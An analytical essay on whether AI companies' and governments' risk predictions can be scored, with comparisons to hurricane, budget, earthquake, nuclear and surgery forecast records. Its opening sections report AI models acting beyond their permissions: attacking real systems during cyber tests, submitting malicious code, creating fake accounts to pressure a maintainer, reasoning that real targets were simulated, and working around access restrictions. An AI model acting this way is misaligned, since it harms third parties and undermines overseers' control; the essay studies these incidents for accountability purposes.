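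Five days later AISI reported a separate incident from its own testing. This time the internet connection was deliberate. AISI explained in its *Incident Report* that it tests models under permissive conditions, with some safety filters off, to learn what they can do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted.

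In July, Anthropic described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. It first responded to AISI's report by saying that the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate AI agents safely, as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On 9 September, Anthropic withdrew its July explanation. It had rerun Mythos 5 from points within the incident with clearer signs that the targets were real, and the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now blamed biased reasoning and recklessness, and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

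It also conceded that its checks before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". That admission concerns the method behind the June rating and leaves open whether the rating itself was wrong. The rating concerned significantly harmful outcomes, and the risk report behind it was about paths to catastrophe. The incidents were serious precursors to such outcomes. They are a reason to raise the estimate, as Anthropic did, but they can't show that "very low" was a mistake, because even a very low risk may produce an occasional precursor.

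A fourth incident weakens the earlier ratings more. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems, but Anthropic discovered this only in August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic therefore did not know about the break-in when it rated the risk from Opus 4.6 as "very low but not negligible" in February.

Anthropic maintains that the incidents revealed worse examples of the kinds of misalignment it had already described, but no new kind. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, quotes Anthropic's earlier conclusion, from April, that Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk. If an unexpectedly severe form of a known fault doesn't count as an unknown propensity, almost no incident could contradict this prediction.

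Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, give a reason to score predictions by what a model does. In simulated replays of AISI's test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It often attacked even where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The team found similar results in models from other companies, and advises evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a company could excuse every attack because the model "thought it was a test", it would rarely have to record a wrong prediction.

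### A new prediction, and a month of evidence

In the same September report, Anthropic predicted that the misaligned behaviours were "unlikely to arise in ordinary use", where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. One month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. A summary on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026), notes that the cases described in detail arose during tasks unrelated to attacks, such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling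 in forms.

A fair scorer couldn't mark the September prediction as failed on the basis of the October cases, although they look like a quick failure. Anthropic considered those cases significantly less severe and found that they had minimal real-world impact. They came from evaluations and from use inside the company, and "ordinary use" might mean only customers' use. Some may also have happened before September, in which case they can't test a prediction made then. But working around a restriction to finish a task is much the same fault as the recklessness Anthropic had described. To be scored, the prediction would have needed to specify a severity level, a period and a definition of ordinary use.

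It would also have needed a denominator, because the frequency of such behaviour depends enormously on what one divides by.

| Runs considered | Runs with a serious unauthorised action | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All transcripts in Anthropic's widest search (481 million) | 7 | 1 in 69 million |
| Cybersecurity tests in its first search that may have had internet access (141,000) | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| AISI's runs of Mythos 5 (43) | 9 | 1 in 5 |
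| Anthropic's simulated version of a faulty test, with Mythos 5 | Share reported only | About 4 in 5 |

The rows don't contradict one another, because they cover different models and conditions. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model had no chance to attack anyone, while the simulated test in the last row had no permitted solution. But "unlikely" could accurately describe the result in the top row and not the one in the bottom row.

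### Why an incident report is not a score

Anthropic deserves credit for publishing all this, including an analysis that overturned its own earlier explanation, and for giving METR wide access for an independent investigation. But incident reports describe what happened, not what the company had expected. Two companies that each disclose three break-ins in a year could publish identical reports, even if the first had understood its models and predicted two to five break-ins, while the second had misjudged its models and put the chance of even one at 1%.

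Incident reports, like the intelligence agencies' post-mortems of the 1970s, leave out the occasions when nothing went wrong. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts does include the cases where nothing was found. The company also plans to set clear criteria for what it will report and when, which should make it harder to choose which incidents to report after they happen.

A prediction about test runs could be checked quickly. If Anthropic had told AISI beforehand to expect unsanctioned actions in 1% of runs, the chance of seeing them in nine or more of 43 runs would have been less than one in a billion, assuming the runs were independent. If it had predicted 20%, nine would have been very close to the expected number. Anthropic has since found that two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful actions in about 30% of its simulated replays. It could write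 down the rate it expects for the next model before testing it.

### Written estimates as evidence

A written probability can be used against the company that wrote it. The Future of Life Institute notes that plaintiffs have sued OpenAI and Google for wrongful death, alleging that their chatbots encouraged people to harm themselves. Such cases often depend on what a company knew and what precautions it skipped. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that a party is careless if it skips a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a company's engineers write that a missing filter carries a 2% chance of causing $500 million in damage. The expected loss is $10 million, so if the filter would have cost $3 million, the company has supplied most of the plaintiff's argument. Courts rarely apply the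 formula this mechanically. Having no estimate is a poor defence, since courts also ask what a careful company would have known, but the plaintiff would then need experts to construct one.

Regulators can demand the same documents. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can subpoena a company's papers and act against deceptive practices. A company has reason to worry about a private forecast if it publicly calls a safeguard robust while its staff expect testers to break it within a month. The risk comes from the difference between the two statements, and the company could remove that difference by publishing the forecast.

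Companies that sell shares face further rules. Since 1995, American law has protected many forward-looking statements that come with meaningful warnings, but not those made in an initial public offering. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong, though it can mislead investors if the company leaves out important facts about its basis. A company that sincerely put a risk at 5% and then suffered the event has therefore not lied. But if its own record shows that events it calls 5% likely happen 30% of the time, and it keeps telling investors 5%, the record may be an important fact it left out. Companies that keep scores and ignore them therefore face the most legal risk, while those that never keep scores avoid creating this evidence. Later proposals to protect candid records are meant to change this.

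Governments can act on a stated danger without going to court. According to the Future of Life Institute, the US Commerce Department ordered Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, citing national security. Whatever the order was based on, a company that has had a product suspended will think carefully before writing that its next one is more dangerous. Competition also limits what companies write. Anthropic acknowledged in June that, for competitive reasons, it could not be fully open about how much AI speeds up its own research.

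These pressures give companies good reason to prefer words to numbers. Lawyers may have chosen Anthropic's wording, or its staff may have felt too unsure to give a figure, as Kent's colleagues at the CIA often did.

### What a company gains by keeping score

The most direct benefit of checking predictions is better decisions. Suppose a company is 90% sure its filters will survive the first month after release. A break would cost $5 million, and a backup system costs $1 million. At 90%, the expected loss is $0.5 million, so the company skips the backup. But if filters it was 90% sure of have survived only 60% of the time, the expected loss is $2 million, and it should buy the backup. The company could learn this from a private record, though that record could still be subpoenaed.

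Candour can also earn trust from regulators and evaluators. thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several embarrassing disclosures in the August document, including an instance of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources. Admissions like that make a company's reassurances easier to believe. METR publicly concluded that the February risk report did not adequately support its rating for automated research, and Anthropic still had METR test Mythos 5 before the June release. But this trust is fragile, and regulators might hold a year of poor published scores against a company despite its candour.

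A scored record would also help test the suspicion that AI companies exaggerate the dangers of their products to make them sound powerful. In June, Anthropic described Mythos 5 as able to help well-resourced attackers significantly, which a sceptic can read as either a warning or an advertisement. If the company put probabilities on such warnings, readers could check them against what happened. The suspicion would have little support if events the company called 20% likely happened about 20% of the time, but it would be justified if they happened only 2% of the time.

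## What governments require and whether they score themselves

A company that would not volunteer a probability might still give one if the law required it. Of the main rules now written for the most capable AI models, only Europe's rules call for a forecast. None of the rules in Europe, California or New York requires anyone to compare a company's predictions with what happened. Governments also forecast risks themselves, and their record of checking those forecasts is not much better.

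### The forecast that Europe asks for

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but the Commission accepts its safety and security chapter as a way for makers of the most advanced models to meet their duties under the AI Act. A company that signs must define risk tiers, which are measurable levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be beyond any the model has reached. For each risk with tiers, the company must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has already reached.

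The estimate may be a range of dates or a full probability distribution. It may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other companies, and it must come with reasons, assumptions and uncertainties. METR (2025) published a sample framework for companies to copy, which includes a section for these timelines.

This counts as a forecast, but the company is predicting its own products, so it can make a late date come true by delaying a model. It also has a reason to name a late date, since an early one would lead people to ask whether the safeguards will be ready.

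The code is less strict about the risks themselves. Signatories must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but the code lets them use words such as "moderate" and "unlikely", so Anthropic's "very low" would meet the requirement.

Two other provisions come close to scoring. Before releasing a model, a company must tell the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, which foreseeable conditions would invalidate its argument that the model is safe. If one of those conditions occurs, it must update its report and explain the change in a dated log. If a company had listed "our filters do not cover some of the traffic" as a condition and then discovered a gap like Anthropic's eleven-month one, it would have had to record that its argument had failed. But the company chooses the conditions, and it can choose ones that are unlikely to embarrass it.

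The other provision concerns the safety margin that a company adds when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for weaknesses in the assessment, and the code gives "historical accuracy of similar assessments" as an example in brackets. A company needs a record of past accuracy to allow for it, but none of the code's ten commitments requires a company to keep one.

### What California and New York ask for

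The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which borrows much of its wording, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The main duties in both apply to companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and train models using more than a set amount of computing power. These companies must publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk with each major release. They must also send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally.

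Neither law requires companies to estimate when a model will reach a higher level of danger, or to give a probability. Both define catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The company decides whether a 1% chance is material.

| | EU code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
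| Forecast of future danger levels | Yes, as dates or probabilities | No | No |
| Who receives the risk assessments | AI Office | Public, in summary; Office of Emergency Services for internal use | Public, in summary; an office in the Department of Financial Services for internal use |
| How long companies keep the material | Ten years for test results and safeguards, five for incident records; no period given for the timelines | Five years, for whatever they redact from published documents | Same as California |
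| What the public sees | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Frameworks and release reports, but not internal-use summaries | Same as California |
| Must anyone score the predictions? | No | No | No |

The EU's AI Office receives the unredacted document that contains the timelines, but the code doesn't say how long the office must keep it. This gap matters because the timelines are the easiest part to score.

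Both state laws somewhat reduce the legal risk of candour. They forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempt reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company carefully estimated the chance of a disaster at 5% and the disaster then happened, it should therefore not face state penalties for the estimate, although the exemption doesn't cover lawsuits brought under other laws.

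The bigger weakness is what counts as an outcome. Under both laws, a "critical safety incident" means death or injury from stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, or a model deceiving its developer, outside tests designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. The break-ins by Claude Mythos 5 would probably not qualify, since they injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law had also missed a hack involving OpenAI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. Such hacks are the precursor events that could test a forecast within a year or two. The EU code does better. It requires a report within five days of learning that a model was involved in a serious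 cybersecurity breach, and it treats near misses as possible grounds for revising an assessment.

### One forecast, from the company to the file

Suppose that in March 2027 a company that has signed the EU code estimates a 30% chance that it will have a model above its current highest tier for cyberattacks by the end of that year. It sends its framework to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The public version is a summary and may omit the estimate.

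In November the company's new model passes the tier. The forecast has a Brier score of 0.49, worse than a guess of 50% would have scored. The company reports the test results to the AI Office by the time it releases the model. It updates its framework, notes in the log that the tier has been reached, and gives a date for the next tier. The AI Office now has the forecast in one document and the outcome in another, but no one compares them because no rule requires it.

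If the model had not arrived, the score would have been 0.09, and nobody would have recorded that either. The company would have moved the date at its next review. The code requires a review, at least every 12 months, of whether the framework is adequate and whether the company has followed it. This is process accountability, which means judging people by how they reached a prediction rather than by whether they were right (outcome accountability).

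In California the same forecast would probably never reach the state. If the company did mention it in a quarterly summary, the Office of Emergency Services would keep it confidential, exempt from the state's public records law. The company would report any incident separately, within 15 days of discovering it (New York allows 72 hours). From 2027 the office will publish a yearly report on incidents, but it will combine the information and remove names, so no outsider could match an incident to the company that had thought it unlikely. New York will start similar reports in 2028.

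Scoring would take regulators little time. If five companies each gave timelines for four risks, the AI Office would have 20 forecasts a year to score. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggested a pace of one judgment per person per day for intelligence estimates. At that pace, one official could score the 20 forecasts in about a month.

A defender of the laws could argue that scoring is premature. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank comparison of the state laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The argument has some merit, because requiring scores to be published while companies may still answer in words instead of numbers would mostly encourage them to use words. But it applies only to publication and penalties, and doesn't explain why a regulator shouldn't compare two documents already in its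 files.

New York could close the gap most easily. Its new office can add reporting requirements by regulation, without waiting for the legislature (Wiley Rein, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (Edinger, 2026) describes a bill that requires yearly independent audits of companies' safety practices. The governor signed it in July, according to Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Auditing practices is again process accountability, but an auditor who reads the previous year's assessments would be well placed to judge how accurate they were.

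### What governments have predicted about AI

The government bodies that specialise in AI mostly measure what models can do rather than forecast it. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, Britain's AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity task a model could complete unaided was doubling about every eight months. If that continued for two years, the length would increase eightfold, but AISI gave no probability that it would. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has published tests comparing Chinese models with American ones, which also describe models at a given date. The EU AI Office collects other people's forecasts and is not known to have published any of its own.

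The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes with the backing of some 30 governments, has gone further by publishing numerical projections with dates. Its interim edition of May 2024 projected that by the end of 2026, if recent trends continued, some models would use 40 to 100 times as much training computation as the largest models published in 2023. The full edition of January 2025 put the figure at roughly 100 times, rising to 10,000 times by 2030.

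That projection falls due this month, and it will be awkward to mark. Companies seldom disclose how much computation they use, so a scorer would have to rely on outside estimates. The condition is a worse problem. Training computation had been growing about fourfold a year, and three years of that gives

4³ = 64 times

which is inside the interim range. The projection is therefore little more than the trend multiplied out. If the real figure turns out to be 20 times, the trend did not continue and the statement was never wrong. The later editions update the evidence and replace old projections with new ones, but they don't include a list of earlier projections marked right or wrong.

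Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has come closest to making a forecast that can be scored. In January 2024 it judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. On the fixed scale used in British intelligence assessments, that phrase means a probability of at least 95%, so the forecast's Brier score would be at most 0.0025 if it was right and at least 0.90 if it was wrong.

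The two years ended in January 2026. Attacks did increase. The centre handled 204 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. But the centre had forecast that AI would cause an increase, and a count of incidents can't show how many would have happened without AI. In May 2025 the centre published a new assessment that ran to 2027 and built on the old one without scoring it, much like the AI Futures Project's timeline updates.

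### Britain's risk register and the pandemic

Governments have longer experience with other dangers. Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified assessment of emergencies that might strike the country. The 2017 edition said that an influenza pandemic might kill between 20,000 and 750,000 people, and that a new infectious disease might make several thousand people ill and kill up to 100.

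Covid-19 was a new infectious disease, and it killed more than 200,000 people in the UK, over 2,000 times the figure in the register's entry for such diseases. If one scores it against the pandemic entry instead, the forecast was good, because the death toll was comfortably within the range. Whether the forecast failed depends on which entry one uses, and nobody had written a rule beforehand for choosing between them.

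The public inquiry into the pandemic, led by the retired judge Heather Hallett, was harsher in its first report, published in July 2024. It concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Planners had relied on a single "reasonable worst-case scenario", influenza, and had thought too little about preventing a disease from spreading, as opposed to coping with its effects. The inquiry also found that ministers had received too narrow a range of scientific advice, and that officials had not acted on the lessons of earlier exercises. It recommended assessing a range of scenarios, holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, and bringing in outsiders to challenge the plans.

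This review was far more thorough than any that an AI forecast has had, and it focused on the right problem, which was that planners had imagined the wrong kind of disease. A Brier score would not have revealed that mistake, because the probability was not the problem. The 2023 edition of the register gave a pandemic a 5% to 25% chance over five years. Britain had five pandemics between 1918 and 2025, which implies a chance of about 21% in any five years, or about 9% counting only the two worst. Both figures fall within the register's range.

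But the inquiry came after a catastrophe and examined only the risk that had materialised, as the CIA's post-mortems did. The 2023 register listed 89 risks. If 20 of them were in the 5% to 25% band, and each had a 15% chance of occurring within five years, about three should occur in that time. If the risks were independent, the chance of seeing none would be only 4%. A yearly count of the risks that occurred would show whether the register's likelihoods were too high or too low overall. Officials would first have to decide what counts as an occurrence, because the stated likelihood applies to the reasonable worst case. For a pandemic, that was a disease far deadlier than Covid-19, so on a strict reading even Covid-19 would not count.

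The 2023 register did not even give AI a five-year likelihood, because it treated AI as a chronic risk, one that builds up over time.

### What regulators stand to lose

Some governments check their own budget forecasts every year, but no such check exists for AI, partly because the regulators are new. New York's AI oversight office made its first full-time hire only in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). By mid-November it had opened registration for AI companies, and the state's attorney general had created a separate enforcement unit (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). An office at that stage will focus on collecting reports before checking their accuracy.

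Even fully staffed regulators will have reasons to avoid numbers. Suppose a regulator receives 20 warnings a year, each giving a 5% chance of a different serious event, and reasonably acts on none of them. If the events are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Critics will then find the written warning in the regulator's files, but they won't look for the warnings that came to nothing. Phrases like "low but not negligible" are safer for the official who has to defend those files.

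Blame for false alarms has the opposite effect. When the US Commerce Department ordered Claude Fable 5 suspended, people could see the company's lost sales but not any attack the order prevented. California, by contrast, has been under pressure for doing too little. Two months after Pho's report on the law's gaps, the Governor of California announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Those steps may be a sensible correction or the swing after a miss that Tetlock and Mellers describe. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) expect California's choices in applying its law to affect AI policy around the world.

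Regulators also depend on the companies for most of what they know. California and New York receive summaries of the internal-use assessments written by the companies themselves. AISI tests models by agreement because no statute compels access, and it might lose access to the next model if it produced a table showing which company's predictions had failed most often. To help with this, Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York also charges the companies for its office's running costs. They can't withhold the money, so the office has the steady funding that the intelligence agencies' prediction market lacked.

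Elections can end a record even more abruptly. President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI in January 2025, and that June his administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute as CAISI and gave it a different mission. New leaders have little reason to keep scoring their predecessors' forecasts, except the ones that failed. The administration also wants one federal law to replace the many state ones, which could end the records kept under them. California and New York already allow their offices to accept a federal incident-reporting standard instead of their own. New York's law requires companies that switch to keep sending the state a copy of each report, but California's doesn't, so California's record of incidents could end.

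## Accuracy records that have lasted

Some accuracy records have survived changes of government and years of embarrassing results. The National Hurricane Center's *Forecast Verification* archives annual reports on the errors in the center's storm forecasts going back to 1968. Other records have lasted in budget forecasting, earthquake science, nuclear safety and heart surgery. All have flaws, and the earthquake project no longer produces new forecasts in its original form. But work on each continued after it published results that made somebody look bad.

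### Hurricane forecasts

During a storm, the US National Hurricane Center issues a new forecast every six hours, giving the storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead. After the season, its staff compare each forecast with the "best track", their reconstruction of what the storm did. They score the original forecast even if the Center issued a special update soon afterwards (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026, *Forecast Verification Report*), so correcting a forecast doesn't remove the mistake from the record.

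Some storms are easier to forecast than others, so the Center also measures skill, the percentage by which it beats a simple model based on past storms and the current storm's motion:

skill = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

In 2025 the Center's two-day forecasts for Atlantic storms had an average error of 53.4 nautical miles and a skill of 72%, which implies that the simple model's average error was about 191 nautical miles.

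The baseline is most useful in a bad year. In 2025 the Center's errors in Atlantic wind speed were 40% to 50% above their five-year average for forecasts from 60 hours to five days ahead. But the simple model's errors rose by up to 90%, which suggests that the storms were harder to predict, not that the forecasters had become worse. The Center still missed both its official Atlantic targets for two-day forecasts, which were 52 miles for position and 10 knots for wind speed. Its average wind error was 13.7 knots. A 1993 law requires federal agencies to set such targets and report on them, but it can't explain why the annual reports began, because they are 25 years older than the law.

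The Center also scores its probability forecasts. In 2025 it made 664 forecasts of whether an area of disturbed Atlantic weather would become a tropical cyclone. Its two-day probabilities were generally well calibrated, but in its seven-day outlooks, storms it had given a 10% to 30% chance of forming did so more often than forecast.

The National Hurricane Center's forecasters score themselves, and their colleagues draw the best track, smoothing it by judgment. This arrangement is less of a concern because satellites and aircraft observe the storms and outsiders can repeat the scoring. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center, scored the 2026 season up to 6 September. His figures, reported in Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), show Google DeepMind's model beating the official track forecasts by up to 30% at five days. A 30% reduction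 in 2025's average five-day Atlantic error of 162 miles would be about 49 miles.

A politician who wanted to cut the Center's budget could quote that figure, but the Center has published results like it itself. Cangialosi and colleagues reported that in 2025 DeepMind's model was slightly better than the Center at forecasting Atlantic tracks up to three days ahead, and also beat it in the eastern Pacific from two days to five. A year earlier, Cangialosi and Martinez (2025), in *Forecast Verification Report*, had announced record accuracy for Atlantic track forecasts at every lead time. It helps that the Center can use DeepMind's model to improve its official forecast. Its forecasters worked with Google DeepMind (2026) on the research behind the model.

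The Center can also defend its forecasts on grounds of consistency. Officials who are deciding whether to evacuate a coast need a forecast that doesn't swing back and forth every six hours, and forecasters give up some accuracy to provide one. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the lowest errors overall, but it jumped around while the official forecast moved steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. The Center also measures consistency in its annual reports, so this defense isn't an excuse it came up with after losing on accuracy.

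### Budget forecasts

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has produced the government's official forecasts of the economy and the public finances since 2010. The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* requires it to assess the accuracy of its earlier forecasts at least once a year, publish the assessment and lay it before Parliament. Of the five records, this one is the most clearly required by law. The OBR decides how to make the assessment, and the Treasury may not dictate its methods.

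The results in these records can be poor. In March 2024 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) forecast that the government would borrow £87 billion in the financial year 2024-25. The government borrowed £152 billion, according to the OBR's *Forecast evaluation report* (2026). Tax receipts were almost exactly as forecast, so nearly the whole £65 billion gap came from higher spending. Inflation and interest rates stayed higher than expected, and ministers decided in autumn 2024 to give departments more money. The OBR must base its forecasts on the government's stated policies and may not consider alternatives, so part of the gap arose because those policies changed.

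An older projection shows how a total can hide mistakes. In July 2020, early in the pandemic, the OBR's central scenario put borrowing in 2024-25 at £116 billion, only £36 billion too low. It had underestimated spending by £216 billion and receipts by £180 billion, and the errors mostly cancelled. Anyone who scored only borrowing would conclude that the OBR had forecast 2024-25 more accurately five years ahead than one year ahead.

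The OBR chose to examine that scenario instead of its official forecast of March 2020, which it had finished before anyone understood the scale of the pandemic. The choice is reasonable, and the OBR put the figures for the official forecast in supplementary tables. But a forecaster that scores itself can decide which of its forecasts get attention. The OBR also assesses criticisms of its own forecasts. Some economists argue that it underestimates how much government spending boosts the economy in the short run. The OBR has tested this repeatedly and so far has found little evidence that they are right.

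Parliament has changed the OBR's role, though not its duty to check its own accuracy. Under the Finance Act 2026, the OBR still forecasts at least twice a year, but it now judges only once a year whether the government is meeting its fiscal rules, the limits ministers set on their own borrowing. The change applies from the financial year that began in April 2025. The *draft charter for budget responsibility autumn 2025* (2026) links this change to advice from the International Monetary Fund and the government's wish for greater certainty about policy.

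The OBR's troubles have come more from its influence than from its accuracy scores. Its chair resigned in December 2025 because outsiders had accessed one of its reports before publication. The OBR had already faced criticism of its forecasts and its power, according to the Treasury Committee's *The Office for Budget Responsibility* (2026). In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *OBR*, an MP pointed out that its estimate of how much room the government has under the fiscal rules moves by an average of £21 billion from one six-monthly forecast to the next. Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that ministers therefore keep adjusting their plans to what is mostly forecast error, and that public investment suffers most.

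This is a strong argument against tying policy so tightly to a single forecast, but a much weaker one against scoring the forecast, since the scores show how large the errors are. The Treasury Committee rejected calls for fundamental reform and, in *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), proposed that the OBR add a ten-year forecast to its five-year one. The committee can also veto the appointment and dismissal of the OBR's leaders, so a chancellor can't simply replace them after a bad forecast.

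### Earthquake forecasts

The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international network of scientists, runs earthquake forecasting models independently of the researchers who built them. *A benchmark database of ten years of prospective next-day earthquake forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers give CSEP their code, which staff at a testing centre install and run every day. Before a test starts, everyone agrees on the region, the range of magnitudes, the statistical tests and the earthquake catalogue that the forecasts will be checked against. According to Schorlemmer, Werner and colleagues (2018), in *The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability*, the rules are this strict because scientists who test a model on past earthquakes may have built knowledge of those earthquakes into it, perhaps without noticing.

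From August 2007 to August 2018, 27 models produced 51,625 next-day forecasts for California, where 597 earthquakes of at least magnitude 3.95 occurred, roughly one a week. In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) mainly examined 21 of the models. Only two passed a test that assumed earthquakes strike independently of one another, while 20 passed one that allowed for clusters. Earthquakes do come in clusters, which makes the counts vary much more than they would if each struck independently. For example, one model expected 678 earthquakes during its run, and 579 occurred. If earthquakes were independent, a count like that would typically vary by about 26 (the square root of 678), so a miss of 99 would be strong evidence against the model. The test that allows for clusters is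 more realistic, but it also makes a mediocre model harder to catch.

The models did worst on the days people care about most. For the days when three large earthquakes and a swarm of smaller ones struck between 2010 and 2014, every model then running had forecast too few earthquakes. The models are much better at predicting aftershocks than the earthquake that sets them off. Bayona and colleagues reported this plainly. One of them, Maximilian Werner, had helped build some of the models, so the forecasters and scorers were not fully separate. But he could not change the forecasts, which had been fixed years before.

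No law compels CSEP to publish anything. Its rules partly serve the same purpose, because researchers who have handed over their code can't quietly withdraw a bad forecast. CSEP's weaknesses are money and upkeep. A private charity, the W. M. Keck Foundation, paid for the start. CSEP had to replace one group's obsolete program, and technical faults left gaps of days or weeks in some models' forecasts. The daily Californian forecasts ended in August 2018, but somebody had kept the files, so the full evaluation could still appear eight years later. CSEP has since moved towards software that lets any researcher repeat a test.

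Government agencies in Italy, New Zealand and the United States also needed the results, because they issue public forecasts from models of the same types. CSEP also tested a separate long-range forecast, which influenced California's building codes and insurance rates, and found that it agreed with the moderate and strong earthquakes of the following decade.

### Nuclear near misses

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tracked accident precursors at nuclear plants since 1979, the year of the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Federal rules require operators to report serious faults and unplanned events, normally within 60 days. NRC analysts then calculate how close each came to core damage, in which the reactor's fuel overheats and begins to melt.

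They treat the failures that happened as certain and multiply the probabilities of the further failures that would have completed the accident. Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from the electricity grid and one of its two emergency generators fails to start. The fuel would be damaged only if the other generator also failed (say 5%), a steam-driven cooling pump failed (5%) and the crew didn't restore power in time (10%). The probability of core damage, given what had already gone wrong, is

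0.05 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00025

or 1 in 4,000. These failure rates are invented. The NRC takes its own from years of experience with similar equipment, and adjusts them when one cause, such as a flood, could disable several parts at once.

The analysts use a different calculation if a part was broken but nobody happened to need it. Say an inspector finds that a pump would not have worked for the past 30 days. The plant loses outside power 0.03 times a year on average, and core damage then follows 2% of the time with the pump broken and 0.1% of the time with it working. The fault added

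0.03 × (30/365) × (0.02 − 0.001) ≈ 0.000047

to the probability of core damage, or about 1 in 21,000.

The NRC calls an event a precursor if it raises the probability of core damage by more than 1 in a million, and a significant precursor if it raises it by more than 1 in 1,000. The last significant precursor was found in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid until only a thin liner was left. The NRC estimated the added probability at about 6 in 1,000. In August 2020 a windstorm cut off the Duane Arnold plant in Iowa from the grid, and the estimate was about 8 in 10,000, just below the threshold for a significant precursor.

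The programme's first report, in 1982, embarrassed its sponsor, the NRC. It used events from 1969 to 1979 to estimate that severe core damage occurred between 1.7 and 4.5 times per thousand years of reactor operation. An official study in 1975 had put the rate at once per 20,000 years, which is 34 to 90 times lower. The industry disputed the new estimate, but the NRC kept the programme. By then, the Three Mile Island accident had made it hard to argue that severe core damage was almost impossible.

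Although it has lasted more than four decades, this is the least complete scored record of the five. The NRC makes the estimates, and they are not scored against outcomes because an American plant has suffered core damage only once since the start of the period covered by the first report. The record can show whether near misses are becoming rarer, but not whether an event rated at 1 in 4,000 really had that chance of ending in disaster. It also depends on the reporting rule. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale, and a weaker reporting rule would give the analysts less data.

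### Heart surgery in New York

New York State has published death rates after coronary bypass surgery since 1990. Hospitals send its Department of Health clinical details of every patient, such as age, heart function and kidney disease. A statistical model uses these to estimate each patient's probability of dying, and the sum of the probabilities is the hospital's expected number of deaths. The department divides actual deaths by expected deaths and multiplies the result by the state's overall death rate. A hospital with 12 actual deaths and 15 expected deaths, in a state with a 2% death rate, has an adjusted death rate of 12/15 × 2%, or 1.6%.

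The department fits its model of expected deaths after the operations, usually to the same patients, so the expected deaths are not a forecast. Expected and actual deaths therefore match statewide, and the yearly reports can rank hospitals but can't show whether surgery is improving everywhere.

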